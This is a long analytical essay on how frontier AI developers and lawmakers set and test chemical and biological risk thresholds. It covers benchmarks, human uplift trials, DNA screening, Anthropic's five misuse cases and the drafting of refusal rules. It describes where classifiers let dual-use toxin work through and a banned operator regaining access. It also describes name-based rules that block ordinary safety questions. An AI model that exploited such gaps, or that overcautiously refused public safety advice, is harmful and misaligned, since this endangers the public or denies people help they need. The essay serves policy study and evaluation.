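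New York's amended RAISE Act has the same exclusion for public information as SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows. The July version of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), applied this exclusion twice. It counted help with a weapon only if the help was "not publicly available", and it excluded public information in a separate clause.

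For industrial chemicals, these exclusions limit the law's scope much as a list of substances does elsewhere. SB 53's casualty figure doesn't exclude chlorine, but chlorine's hazards are described in safety data sheets, accident reports and first-aid guides, and a model that repeats this information creates no catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A developer can leave that material out of its assessment without deciding whether chlorine is a weapon. Information about a little-known nerve agent is less likely to qualify for the exclusions, because less of it is public.

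The exclusion depends on whether someone has published a fact, not on how dangerous the fact is, so a careless publication could immediately remove a serious risk from the law's scope. It also applies only to information. If a model acts as an agent and places orders or operates equipment for a user, the developer cannot rely on the instructions having been public. The exclusion limits the risks that a developer must assess and report, but it gives users no right to an answer, so the developer may still block every question about chlorine.

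### When a model assembles scattered facts

An obvious objection to all of these exclusions is that facts can be more useful collected together than scattered across a hundred places. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, another forum post, responds to sceptics who say that a terrorist could eventually do with Google Scholar anything they could do with a chatbot. It suggests thinking of capability in terms of the resources a task takes. A model that combines many sources makes the information easier to use, even though it may have been available all along.

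The expected-harm formula supports the objection, at least for complicated projects. Suppose a project depends on ten public facts, and sources disagree about each one. A novice who picks the right version of each fact 80% of the time gets all ten right in about 11% of attempts. If a model raises that 80% to 95%, the novice gets all ten right about 60% of the time, even though no single correction looks important. If the project also has a hard step that succeeds 1% of the time, the overall chance of success rises from about 0.11% to 0.6%. With pathway B's figures for attempts and casualties, expected harm rises from about five casualties a year to 30.

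The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the model is right more often than the novice, which researchers have to test with real people. It also leaves out changes in the number of attempts. If more people try because the information is easier to get, expected harm rises further.

The lowest tier for CBRN risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes models that gather public information within a single field, which OpenAI regards as minor help. The next tier, which matches High, includes accurate, detailed help that resembles talking to an expert and that an untrained person would struggle to find online or in a manual. OpenAI therefore treats gathering facts as less serious than correcting mistakes and fitting advice to the user's situation. This seems right, but many conversations involve all three, and the lowest tier also includes some troubleshooting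 and step-by-step guidance.

The objection also arises under SB 53, whose phrase "in a substantially similar form" supports two readings. A lawyer for the state could argue that a long, corrected and personalised explanation has no similar public version, even if each sentence in it does. The state's opponents would reply that the law excludes "information", and that rearranging information does not make it new.

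The objection is weak for the hazards of industrial chemicals. A safety data sheet already collects the main facts about a chemical in one document, and professionals have checked them, so a model that summarises the sheet has very little left to assemble or correct. A model could contribute more to a long project that draws on several fields, including one that involves an ordinary chemical. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to compare the whole conversation with what is publicly available, because searching for each sentence would find a public source in both.

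## What tests of chemical capability show

A model can add little to what a safety data sheet already says, but it may help a lot with a long project. Developers run two kinds of test to find out how much it helps. In a knowledge test, they ask the model chemistry questions and count the correct answers. In a human trial, they give some people the model and others only the internet, and experts compare the results. Knowledge tests are cheap enough to repeat for every release, but they measure only what a model knows. Human trials come much closer to measuring uplift, but they are slow and expensive, and hardly any have dealt with chemistry.

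### Questions that stand in for dangerous ones

Many developers use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains that, to avoid publishing weapons secrets, the team asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. Questions on a single chemical topic can range from harmless to highly sensitive, so for chemistry the team collected questions near the boundary between the two. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to US export controls.

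Because of this design, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that fails the neighbouring questions probably lacks the dangerous facts too. A model that passes may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps, and Li and colleagues warned that such a model is not necessarily unsafe. (They also meant the questions for checking whether a developer had managed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model.)

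By 2025, few models still scored low. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives results for 18 models on the 408 chemistry questions. Guessing would earn 25%, and human experts scored 43.3%. Every model beat the experts, including a small Llama model from Meta that can run on a laptop, which scored 53.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 79.4%. But the expert score comes from only two people, who answered without looking anything up, so beating it shows that a model remembers more than those two specialists but doesn't show that it is a better chemist.

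Developers still use the questions. Amazon ran them on one of its models in January 2026, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). It added picture questions that require a model to recognise a chemical from a drawing of its structure and assess the hazard. Meta includes WMDP among the mostly biological tests in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), and cautions that the set does not cover every ability that could matter in real use.

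Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the method more fully. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. It scored 62.4% on the chemistry questions, near the lower end of 13 open models whose scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection describes Beam's capabilities on this test as limited, although it scored 19 points higher than the two experts. Reflection also warns that higher accuracy "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability", because a model that picks the right option may still fail at a task with many steps.

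A middling score isn't very reassuring either. Reflection did not let the models write anything. It recorded only the letter from A to D to which each model gave the highest probability, so it missed any improvement a model would get from reasoning at length. The best score in November 2026 was also slightly lower than the best in July 2025, although models had improved greatly by then. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, if sixteen months of progress did not raise the top score, the questions probably no longer distinguish strong models from very strong ones.

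The score does help answer the narrower question Reflection faced, which was whether Beam adds materially to what comparable open models already provide. Reflection rated Beam's chemical risk "Limited", meaning that it does not. A ranking on a shared test is reasonable evidence for that rating, but it can't show whether the whole group of models is safe.

### When knowing more is the safer result

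WMDP treats knowledge as a sign of danger, but a model that knows too little about industrial chemicals can also hurt people. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 30,000 prompts about some 1,700 substances, taken mainly from regulators' lists, including those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, European restrictions on chemicals in consumer products and American rules on transporting hazardous materials.

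Some of the prompts ask about a chemical's properties or whether a particular use is allowed, and a model fails these by answering incorrectly. Han and colleagues give the example of a chatbot assuring a user that a poisonous pesticide is safe. Models from 2024, including GPT-4o, did little better than chance on these yes-or-no questions. One small model seemed to do well, but the researchers attributed this to its guessing one answer more often than the other. Other prompts ask how to make a controlled substance, and the safe response to those is usually to refuse.

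SOSBench measures how often models refuse prompts. Shanghai AI Lab describes the benchmark's chemistry part as 600 prompts based on NFPA 704, the American standard for the coloured diamond labels that show firefighters what kind of hazard a tank holds. The standard rates chemicals by hazard, so it covers chlorine as well as chemicals on treaty schedules. In the lab's tests, models refused between 31% and 94% of these prompts.

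The lab also used a second set of harmful chemistry questions. GPT-4o refused 76% of the SOSBench prompts but only 10% of the second set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 75% and 4%. By choosing which result to publish, a developer could make either model appear to refuse most harmful chemistry questions or very few of them.

### A threshold made of test scores

Shanghai AI Lab went further than most by turning its chemistry results into a numerical threshold. It calls this a yellow line, an early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards. The lab gives each model a safety score, which falls when the model answers knowledge questions correctly and rises when it refuses harmful requests. The yellow line is the score a hypothetical model would get by performing at a set level on each of five tests.

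| Test | Level assumed for the line | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP chemistry | 43.3% correct | 56.7% |
| Questions on toxicity and chemical safety | 80% correct | 20% |
| Predicting whether a molecule is toxic | 80% correct | 20% |
| Harmful chemistry questions | 80% refused | 80% |
| SOSBench chemistry | 80% refused | 80% |
| **Average** | | **51.3%** |

Most of the models scored below the 51.3% threshold, including OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 51.1% if one applies the same arithmetic to its published results. The threshold is less precise than its decimal point suggests, since the 43.3% comes from two people and the lab chose the 80% figures as provisional values. The lab calls the threshold a preliminary reference and wants detailed threat modelling before anyone relies on such a number.

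Averaging knowledge with refusals is the bigger problem. A model that knew every answer and refused every harmful request would score 0% on three tests and 100% on two, for an average of 40%, which is below the threshold. A model that refused to discuss chemistry would score 100%. The threshold therefore ranks the second model above the first, even though the first is the one a poison-control nurse needs. A developer could also raise a model's score above the threshold by training it to refuse more, without changing its capabilities, so the threshold doesn't strictly measure capability.

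Shanghai AI Lab acknowledges that test scores may not translate into real-world help. It notes that GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of WMDP questions correctly, but earlier trials with a range of models found no significant advantage over the internet alone.

### Amazon's trial

The best evidence on chemical uplift comes from a trial by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes the trial, in which 527 people wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, some with the help of an unreleased model, and experts graded the plans. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately.

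The participants had limited training. Those in the chemical part needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a degree in the field or have greater experience from work or a hobby. Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners and experts because they thought beginners could not act on technical advice and experts would not need it. The limit on experience also excluded long-serving plant operators.

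The trial produced no direct evidence about chlorine or similar chemicals, because everyone in the chemical part worked on the same substance, which the researchers had assigned and which was not an ordinary industrial chemical. The trial's stated scope was broader. Its definition of a chemical weapon followed the Convention and expressly included the deliberate release of toxic industrial chemicals. Every scenario had to be intended to cause at least 100 casualties, twice the figure in the American state laws but far below the thousands in OpenAI's policy.

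The researchers divided the chemical participants into three groups:

- 45 people planned for a day with an ordinary search engine, then returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model;
- 47 people planned for one day with the search engine and did not return;
- 45 people had the model from the start and planned for one day.

The researchers compared the third group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans to see whether the model helped people plan from scratch. They also compared the first group's revised plans with its original ones to see whether the model helped people improve an existing plan. The second comparison is weaker because no group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement might have come partly from the second day of work.

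At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security graded each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. They scored each stage on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Another expert joined the grading when two scores were far apart.

Gupta and colleagues set their rule for "material uplift" before they collected the data. At least one of the scores had to meet both of these conditions, in both comparisons:

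- **Statistical significance.** The difference had to be significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of scores compared. Without the correction, about one comparison in 20 would look significant by luck even if the model did nothing.
- **Size.** The increase had to be at least 10% of the scale, which is ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. A big enough trial can detect differences too small to matter, and this condition excludes them.

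| Part of the trial | Share of rated cases with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

"Expert-level" meant as good as teaching by someone with a PhD in the subject and experience explaining it to non-experts. The model did best on this measure in chemistry, where it passed the 10% cut-off many times over. However, the researchers could not confirm that it made the chemical plans materially better. They found no improvement in the technical scores, but the security specialists' scores rose when people revised their plans with the model, and came close to the cut-off.

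These results are compatible because they measure different things. The 69% measures how good the instruction was. Material uplift depends on how the plans compared with those of people who had a search engine. If those people did about as well, the instruction made no measurable difference, however good it was. Someone who saw only one of these results might call the model dangerous or harmless, depending on which one it was.

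I would not read the second figure as proof of harmlessness, since a failure to confirm an effect doesn't rule one out.

The trial had about 45 people in a group and used a strict rule, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Participants also had only six hours on the first day, and patient tutoring may matter more over several months.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the experts' estimates with past plots, and the result is a reason to be cautious about those estimates. In a database of 387 chemical plots, attackers used the chemical in 214 cases and caused 100 or more casualties in 11, or about one in 20 of the attacks that went ahead. The technical experts gave the model-assisted plans an average 11% chance of releasing the chemical and the same chance of causing mass casualties, as if almost every release would do so. The real plots had varied aims, which explains part of the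 gap. But the experts were probably much better at judging whether a step was correct than at predicting how an attack would end.

### A cut-off of 2.8

In a 2025 trial, Anthropic used a ratio to judge uplift. The trial was about biological weapons, but it shows how a numerical cut-off works. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose for comparison because they were the easiest alternative to get. The other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

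The internet group scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives the ratio between the two scores as 2.53, below its threshold of 2.8 for stricter safeguards. Anthropic also reports that every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Because the internet group averaged 25%, the Claude group needed 70% to reach the threshold. It fell seven points short, and Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points either way. The result depended just as much on the people who didn't use Claude. If they had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been about 2.9 and the same model would have reached the threshold. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would reduce the average that much. On an easier task, where the internet group averaged 40%, even a perfect score with Claude would have produced a ratio of only 2.5, so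 no model could have reached the threshold.

Amazon's rule uses the difference between scores instead of the ratio. The difference in Anthropic's trial was 38 points, almost four times the ten-point shift that Amazon requires. The result still might not have counted as material uplift under Amazon's rule, because the companies' trials used different tasks and grading, and the rule has other conditions. But a gap that is large under Amazon's rule was below Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic did not base its decision on the ratio alone, and released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards.

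Ratios are especially unreliable when most people score zero. Reflection ran a biological trial with 20 people, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3, another open model. Seventeen of them scored zero. The Kimi group's average was more than 16 times the Beam group's, 6.6 against 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection sensibly did not treat the difference as statistically significant. Its conclusion that neither model gives novices material help is harder to support, because nobody in the trial worked without a model.

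### What remains untested

Published tests cover biology much more than chemistry. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of them wholly or mainly about biology. Reflection supports its biological rating with seven sets of test tasks and the human trial, but describes only one test of chemical knowledge, WMDP. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a table of results on "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", but every test in it is biological. According to its contents list, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had less than a page on chemical risks, followed by a long series of biological results.

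*Mind the Chemical Gap*, from the newsletter osint4cbrne, argues that developers use biology as a stand-in for chemistry and could therefore miss a rise in chemical capability. Amazon's trial partly supports this. The same model gave expert-level instruction in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, so one could not have predicted the chemical figure from the biological one. On material uplift, however, the chemical and biological results agreed. The newsletter also points out that chemical tests measure what a model knows or refuses, and never whether it could help an analyst detect a weapons programme.

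None of the chemical tests involves physical work. Gupta and colleagues accept that their experts could only estimate whether a plan would succeed, since nobody can ethically carry one out. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its biological tests, which leave it unsure how much Claude would help someone through a project lasting months.

Tests using harmless laboratory work could narrow the gap, and biologists have already tried them. Among the studies that Gupta and colleagues list, one tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that AI models had no significant effect on its main measure. In another, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. The models and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that a large gain at a computer may not carry over to laboratory work. The list includes no comparable chemical trial.

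Assigning the substance in advance makes plans easier to compare, but a result for a substance that no factory sells may not apply to an industrial product. A trial that covered both would need separate groups and baselines, and probably several times as many people.

Trial results also go out of date. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reused the planning trial from Opus 4. The company reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, to decide whether weaker protections are enough. For its strongest models, it relies on automated tests and comparisons with earlier models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. This is a reasonable way to decide on safeguards, since the precautions for a weaker model can be applied to a stronger one, but it provides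 no new measurement of how much the stronger model helps.

Better reporting would at least let outsiders see these limits. A 2025 standard called STREAM sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. According to Gupta and colleagues, its creators found no model report that met all the criteria. For chemistry, developers could usefully disclose whether a test concerned a scheduled chemical, an industrial one or both. They could do this without naming the substance, and readers would then know whether a reassuring result was relevant to industrial chemicals such as chlorine.

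## Biological knowledge: where lists of agents work and where they fail

AI developers test their models more thoroughly on biology than on chemistry, and governments can also regulate biology more easily with a list. Experts think a limited set of pathogens could start a pandemic, and few of these are ordinary commercial goods. A government can therefore restrict access to smallpox, for example, without disrupting industry or water treatment.

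| Part | Toxic industrial chemicals | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Substances | Very many, and companies sell some of them in bulk | A limited set of serious concern, with little ordinary trade |
| Size of harm | Depends heavily on the quantity | A small sample can multiply and an infection can spread |
| User | Many workers with modest training handle them | Mostly trained staff in specialised laboratories |
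| Baseline | Safety sheets and manuals explain the hazards | Much of the science is public, but experts dispute how much skill a reader can get from it |
| Evidence | Knowledge tests and one large planning trial | Many knowledge tests, several planning trials and a large laboratory trial |
| Consequence | Restrictions affect water engineers and worried parents | Restrictions affect vaccine researchers, whom a company can identify more easily |

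### Lists and DNA orders

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. This is a test of purpose, like the general purpose criterion in the chemical treaty, but the biological treaty has no inspectors to apply it. It also contains no list of agents, and the lists that exist come from national governments and groups of exporting countries.

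In the United States, laboratories may hold several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, called "select agents", only if they register and follow security rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no overarching federal law on biosafety or biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond those in this programme. The rules exempt small amounts of toxins but not of live pathogens, which can reproduce, so a tonnage threshold that suits chlorine would be useless for a virus.

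Governments can also exert control through the companies that make DNA to order. Before making and shipping the DNA, a supplier can check who the customer is and compare the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A chlorine supplier can check its customers too, but it learns little from the product they order because they all receive the same chemical.

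American rules on this have changed several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding, which another executive order countermanded in mid-2025. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main requirements:

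- anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers;
- those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, and report the orders it flags;
- a benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

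The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But it does not bind laboratories, companies or individuals who use only private money, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. In June, scientists and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which called for mandatory screening, and bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

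Even supporters of screening don't expect it to catch everything. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a bad actor can't tell which suppliers might let an order through. That aim will sometimes conflict with the full disclosure of thresholds and tests that critics of AI companies usually ask for.

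AI companies have mostly not copied the lists into their thresholds. The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, collects the biological thresholds of six members as they stood in May 2025. These thresholds describe users and kinds of help, and none lists organisms. OpenAI came closest by comparing a new threat at its Critical level with the most dangerous class of agents on a US health agency's list.

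A list of pathogens, like the chemical schedules, would be more useful for choosing which conversations to check than for deciding what to refuse, because a poultry farmer has good reason to ask about bird flu.

### What a list of organisms misses

A pathogen is dangerous because of what it does, such as spreading easily or causing severe disease, and its name is only a rough guide to that. A listed pathogen shares many harmless genes with unlisted relatives, and an unlisted organism may carry a gene that would make another organism more harmful. The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023) therefore advised moving away from relying only on lists of regulated pathogens and toxins.

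The 2024 federal framework was to make that shift in stages. It began with sequences that best matched a regulated agent and exempted those also found in unregulated organisms. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the government also asked suppliers to try to screen for other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, and was to revisit the definition by October 2026. Under the new policy, NIST maintains the list of sequences and the method for choosing them.

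A definition based on function closes some gaps, but it requires knowing what each sequence does. Chemical regulators had a similar problem when they lacked basic toxicity data for many common products. Lists also depend on past discoveries. The virus that caused COVID-19 was on no list in 2019 because nobody had identified it.

Knowing the function still doesn't reveal the purpose. Vaccine researchers study how viruses spread and escape the immune system, and someone trying to make a virus more harmful would need much of the same knowledge and many of the same methods. A classifier that blocked those methods would also block the vaccine work.

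In July 2026, the US government tried to set limits on this research with a policy on experiments that could make a biological agent more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify such an agent, including one they first designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless an "entity of concern", such as certain countries, is involved. The policy therefore starts to apply at the physical experiment, which officials can inspect, but most of what a chatbot contributes comes before that stage.

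AI design tools make lists harder to use because they can propose sequences that don't closely resemble any listed one. NIST has warned that current screening tools might not detect some of these sequences. Bengio and colleagues report the first case of a model designing a whole viral genome, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. In one survey they cite, 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the leading tools was both risky and freely available. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

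A design on a computer may not work, and the Congressional Research Service points out that somebody has to make and test it to find out. DNA screening comes at that stage, so it is worth improving even if it misses some designs. One proposal is to mark the designs themselves. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A supplier could then recognise a design from a participating tool, but a missing watermark would prove little, since many tools are open source and their users need not add one.

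### Toxins

Both treaties cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The biological treaty covers them whatever their origin, and the chemical treaty covers them because they meet its definition of a toxic chemical. Ricin and saxitoxin, which is made by algae and builds up in shellfish, are on both the chemical treaty's Schedule 1 and the select-agent list. Botulinum toxin is a select agent but not on any chemical schedule.

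In some ways toxins behave more like chemicals than pathogens do. They do not spread from person to person, so the harm depends on the amount, which is why the select-agent rules can exempt small quantities. DNA screening can help with protein toxins, because genes encode proteins, but regulators have to control small-molecule toxins by other means.

Like industrial chemicals, toxins have both harmful and legitimate uses, though on a tiny scale. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use minute doses to treat migraines and muscle spasms. The CIA once stockpiled saxitoxin, which is now an essential tool for studying nerves. Anthropic and OpenAI put chemical and biological weapons in the same threshold, so they don't have to classify toxins as one or the other. Magic and G42, whose policies cover only biological weapons, would have to decide whether ricin counts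 as one.

### Anthropic's five cases

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, these cases are the first such evidence from any private company. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions to protect the scientists, so outsiders can't check its interpretation.

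| Case | Research | What happened to the requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The classifier blocked them |
| 2 | Plans to study how bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A grant application about how relatives of smallpox evade immunity | Claude helped to write the whole application |
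| 4 | A catalogue of venom toxins and a program for designing new ones, with medical aims | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| 5 | The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases, but the operator behind the first regained access within days. Some headlines simplified the episode. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists, and Ortutay's Associated Press story, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), classed the research among efforts by "bad actors". Anthropic was more careful, calling the users working scientists and writing, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

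The requests did not show whether the purpose was legitimate. All five projects had a plausible peaceful use. The research in the third case, for example, would be equally useful for weakening a virus and for preserving or strengthening its defences. More text would not necessarily have helped. The second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the work was still dual use at the end.

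The first case raised suspicion partly because the scientists, whom the application presented as civilians, planned to do the work at a military research institute. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. That could be a sign of concealment, but scientists also hide details from rivals, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which it was.

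Even an honest answer about purpose might be wrong. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. If a chatbot had asked one of them the reason for a request, the answer would have been sincere and reassuring. Users who openly state malicious aims are easier to catch, but Anthropic regards such statements as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated.

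The toxin cases also show a mismatch between the safeguard and the user. Anthropic had built the classifier mainly to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, the concern described in CB-1. The scientists were professionals working on new compounds, which is closer to CB-2, so the classifier let most of their work through by design.

In both toxin cases, Anthropic says it banned the accounts for using Claude from a region where it doesn't offer service. Location is easier to establish than intention, and Anthropic can enforce a rule about it without deciding what a venom study is for. But a ban by region also stops ordinary civilian science, which made up most of the roughly 35 research efforts Anthropic found when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states.

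Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. But a job at a real laboratory does not prove that a user's purpose is peaceful. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and in the first case the institution itself was the worry. A company that vets users therefore also has to judge which institutions and governments to trust.

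The cases also do not show that Claude brought anyone close to a weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude's help in the bird flu case was mainly clerical and limited by the weak models, and it does not treat the five cases as evidence of an imminent threat. They are better evidence about how hard it is to judge a user's purpose than about uplift.

### Whether a model can teach laboratory skill

These users already knew how to work in a laboratory. The lower thresholds concern people who don't, and their success depends a good deal on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing a task and find hard to write down. If lacking that knowledge is a high barrier, a model that only gives instructions adds little. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly warned that information alone may not be enough without laboratory access and dangerous materials.

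In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier and create a false sense of security. They give an example from chemistry, in which a Norwegian ultranationalist carried out complex syntheses to build an explosive, and take it as evidence that a motivated person can complete difficult technical work. They also cite earlier efforts to document the steps for producing viruses, and they identify elements of success that a model can describe.

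They then questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude from this that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The argument works best against the assumption that practical skill can never be written down. It is weaker as a measure of uplift, because a novice may not be able to carry out accurate instructions. One bomb-maker's success is also little evidence of how many others tried and failed.

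*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial of 153 novices that Gupta and colleagues list. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers off. Nobody taught the participants the procedures or told them which materials to use.

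| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

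Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the study, those with AI came to see it as less valuable, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Computer-based tests gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports the fourfold gain in accuracy. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. In a virology test that Bengio and colleagues cite, a 2025 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems, which suggests models have some practical know-how, at least on paper.

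The laboratory trial supports the sceptics on the narrow question, since AI did not noticeably raise the number of novices who finished. But it doesn't show that a lack of tacit knowledge always stops novices, because five people finished the sequence after eight weeks of practice with no teacher and only the internet for help. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

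Only nine participants in total finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. Their participants also used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those now on sale.

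## From threshold to answer: deciding which chemistry questions to refuse

Once a developer has concluded that a model crosses a threshold, or that it can't rule this out, it has to decide which questions the model should answer and which it should refuse. The threshold is little help with this, because it describes a type of user and a scale of damage, while the model receives a sentence or two about a chemical.

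Developers apply a threshold through several safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes five: filtering the training data, further training after that, monitoring, access control, and tests before release. Clifford warns in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview of such methods for policymakers, that "none are wholly reliable", which is a good reason to use more than one.

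Three ordinary questions show what these safeguards have to deal with:

- A plant engineer wants to know how much chlorine workers may breathe during a shift.
- A parent has mixed two cleaning products, and the bathroom smells sharp.
- An emergency planner wants to know how far to evacuate people if a tank leaks.

All three questions concern poisonous gas, and in each case a good answer makes somebody safer. The answers are also public. Regulators publish exposure limits, and American fire crews carry a government handbook that gives evacuation distances.

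### Writing the rules

Someone first has to write down what the model may discuss. Anthropic calls the rules for its classifiers a constitution. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In another example, from January 2026, Anthropic says Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals.

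Mustard and Schedule 1 chemicals are easy cases, because mustard has little in common with mustard gas except the name, and Schedule 1 chemicals have hardly any peaceful use. Dual-use chemicals such as chlorine are harder. A developer could write a rule based on the names of substances or on the steps of making a weapon, and the two rules would fail in different cases.

| Request | Rule about substance names | Rule about weapon-making steps |
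|---|---|---|
| The engineer's exposure limits | Blocks it | Allows it |
| The parent's cleaning products | Blocks the answer if it names the gas, even if the parent didn't | Allows it |
| The planner's evacuation distances | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Help with making a nerve agent | Blocks it if the agent is on the list | Blocks it |
| Help with misusing chlorine that someone has already bought | Blocks it | May allow it, because there is nothing to make |

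A rule that refuses any question naming a hazardous chemical also blocks safety advice, which has to name the hazard. Exceptions for words such as "safety" or "first aid" would not help for long, since anyone can type those words.

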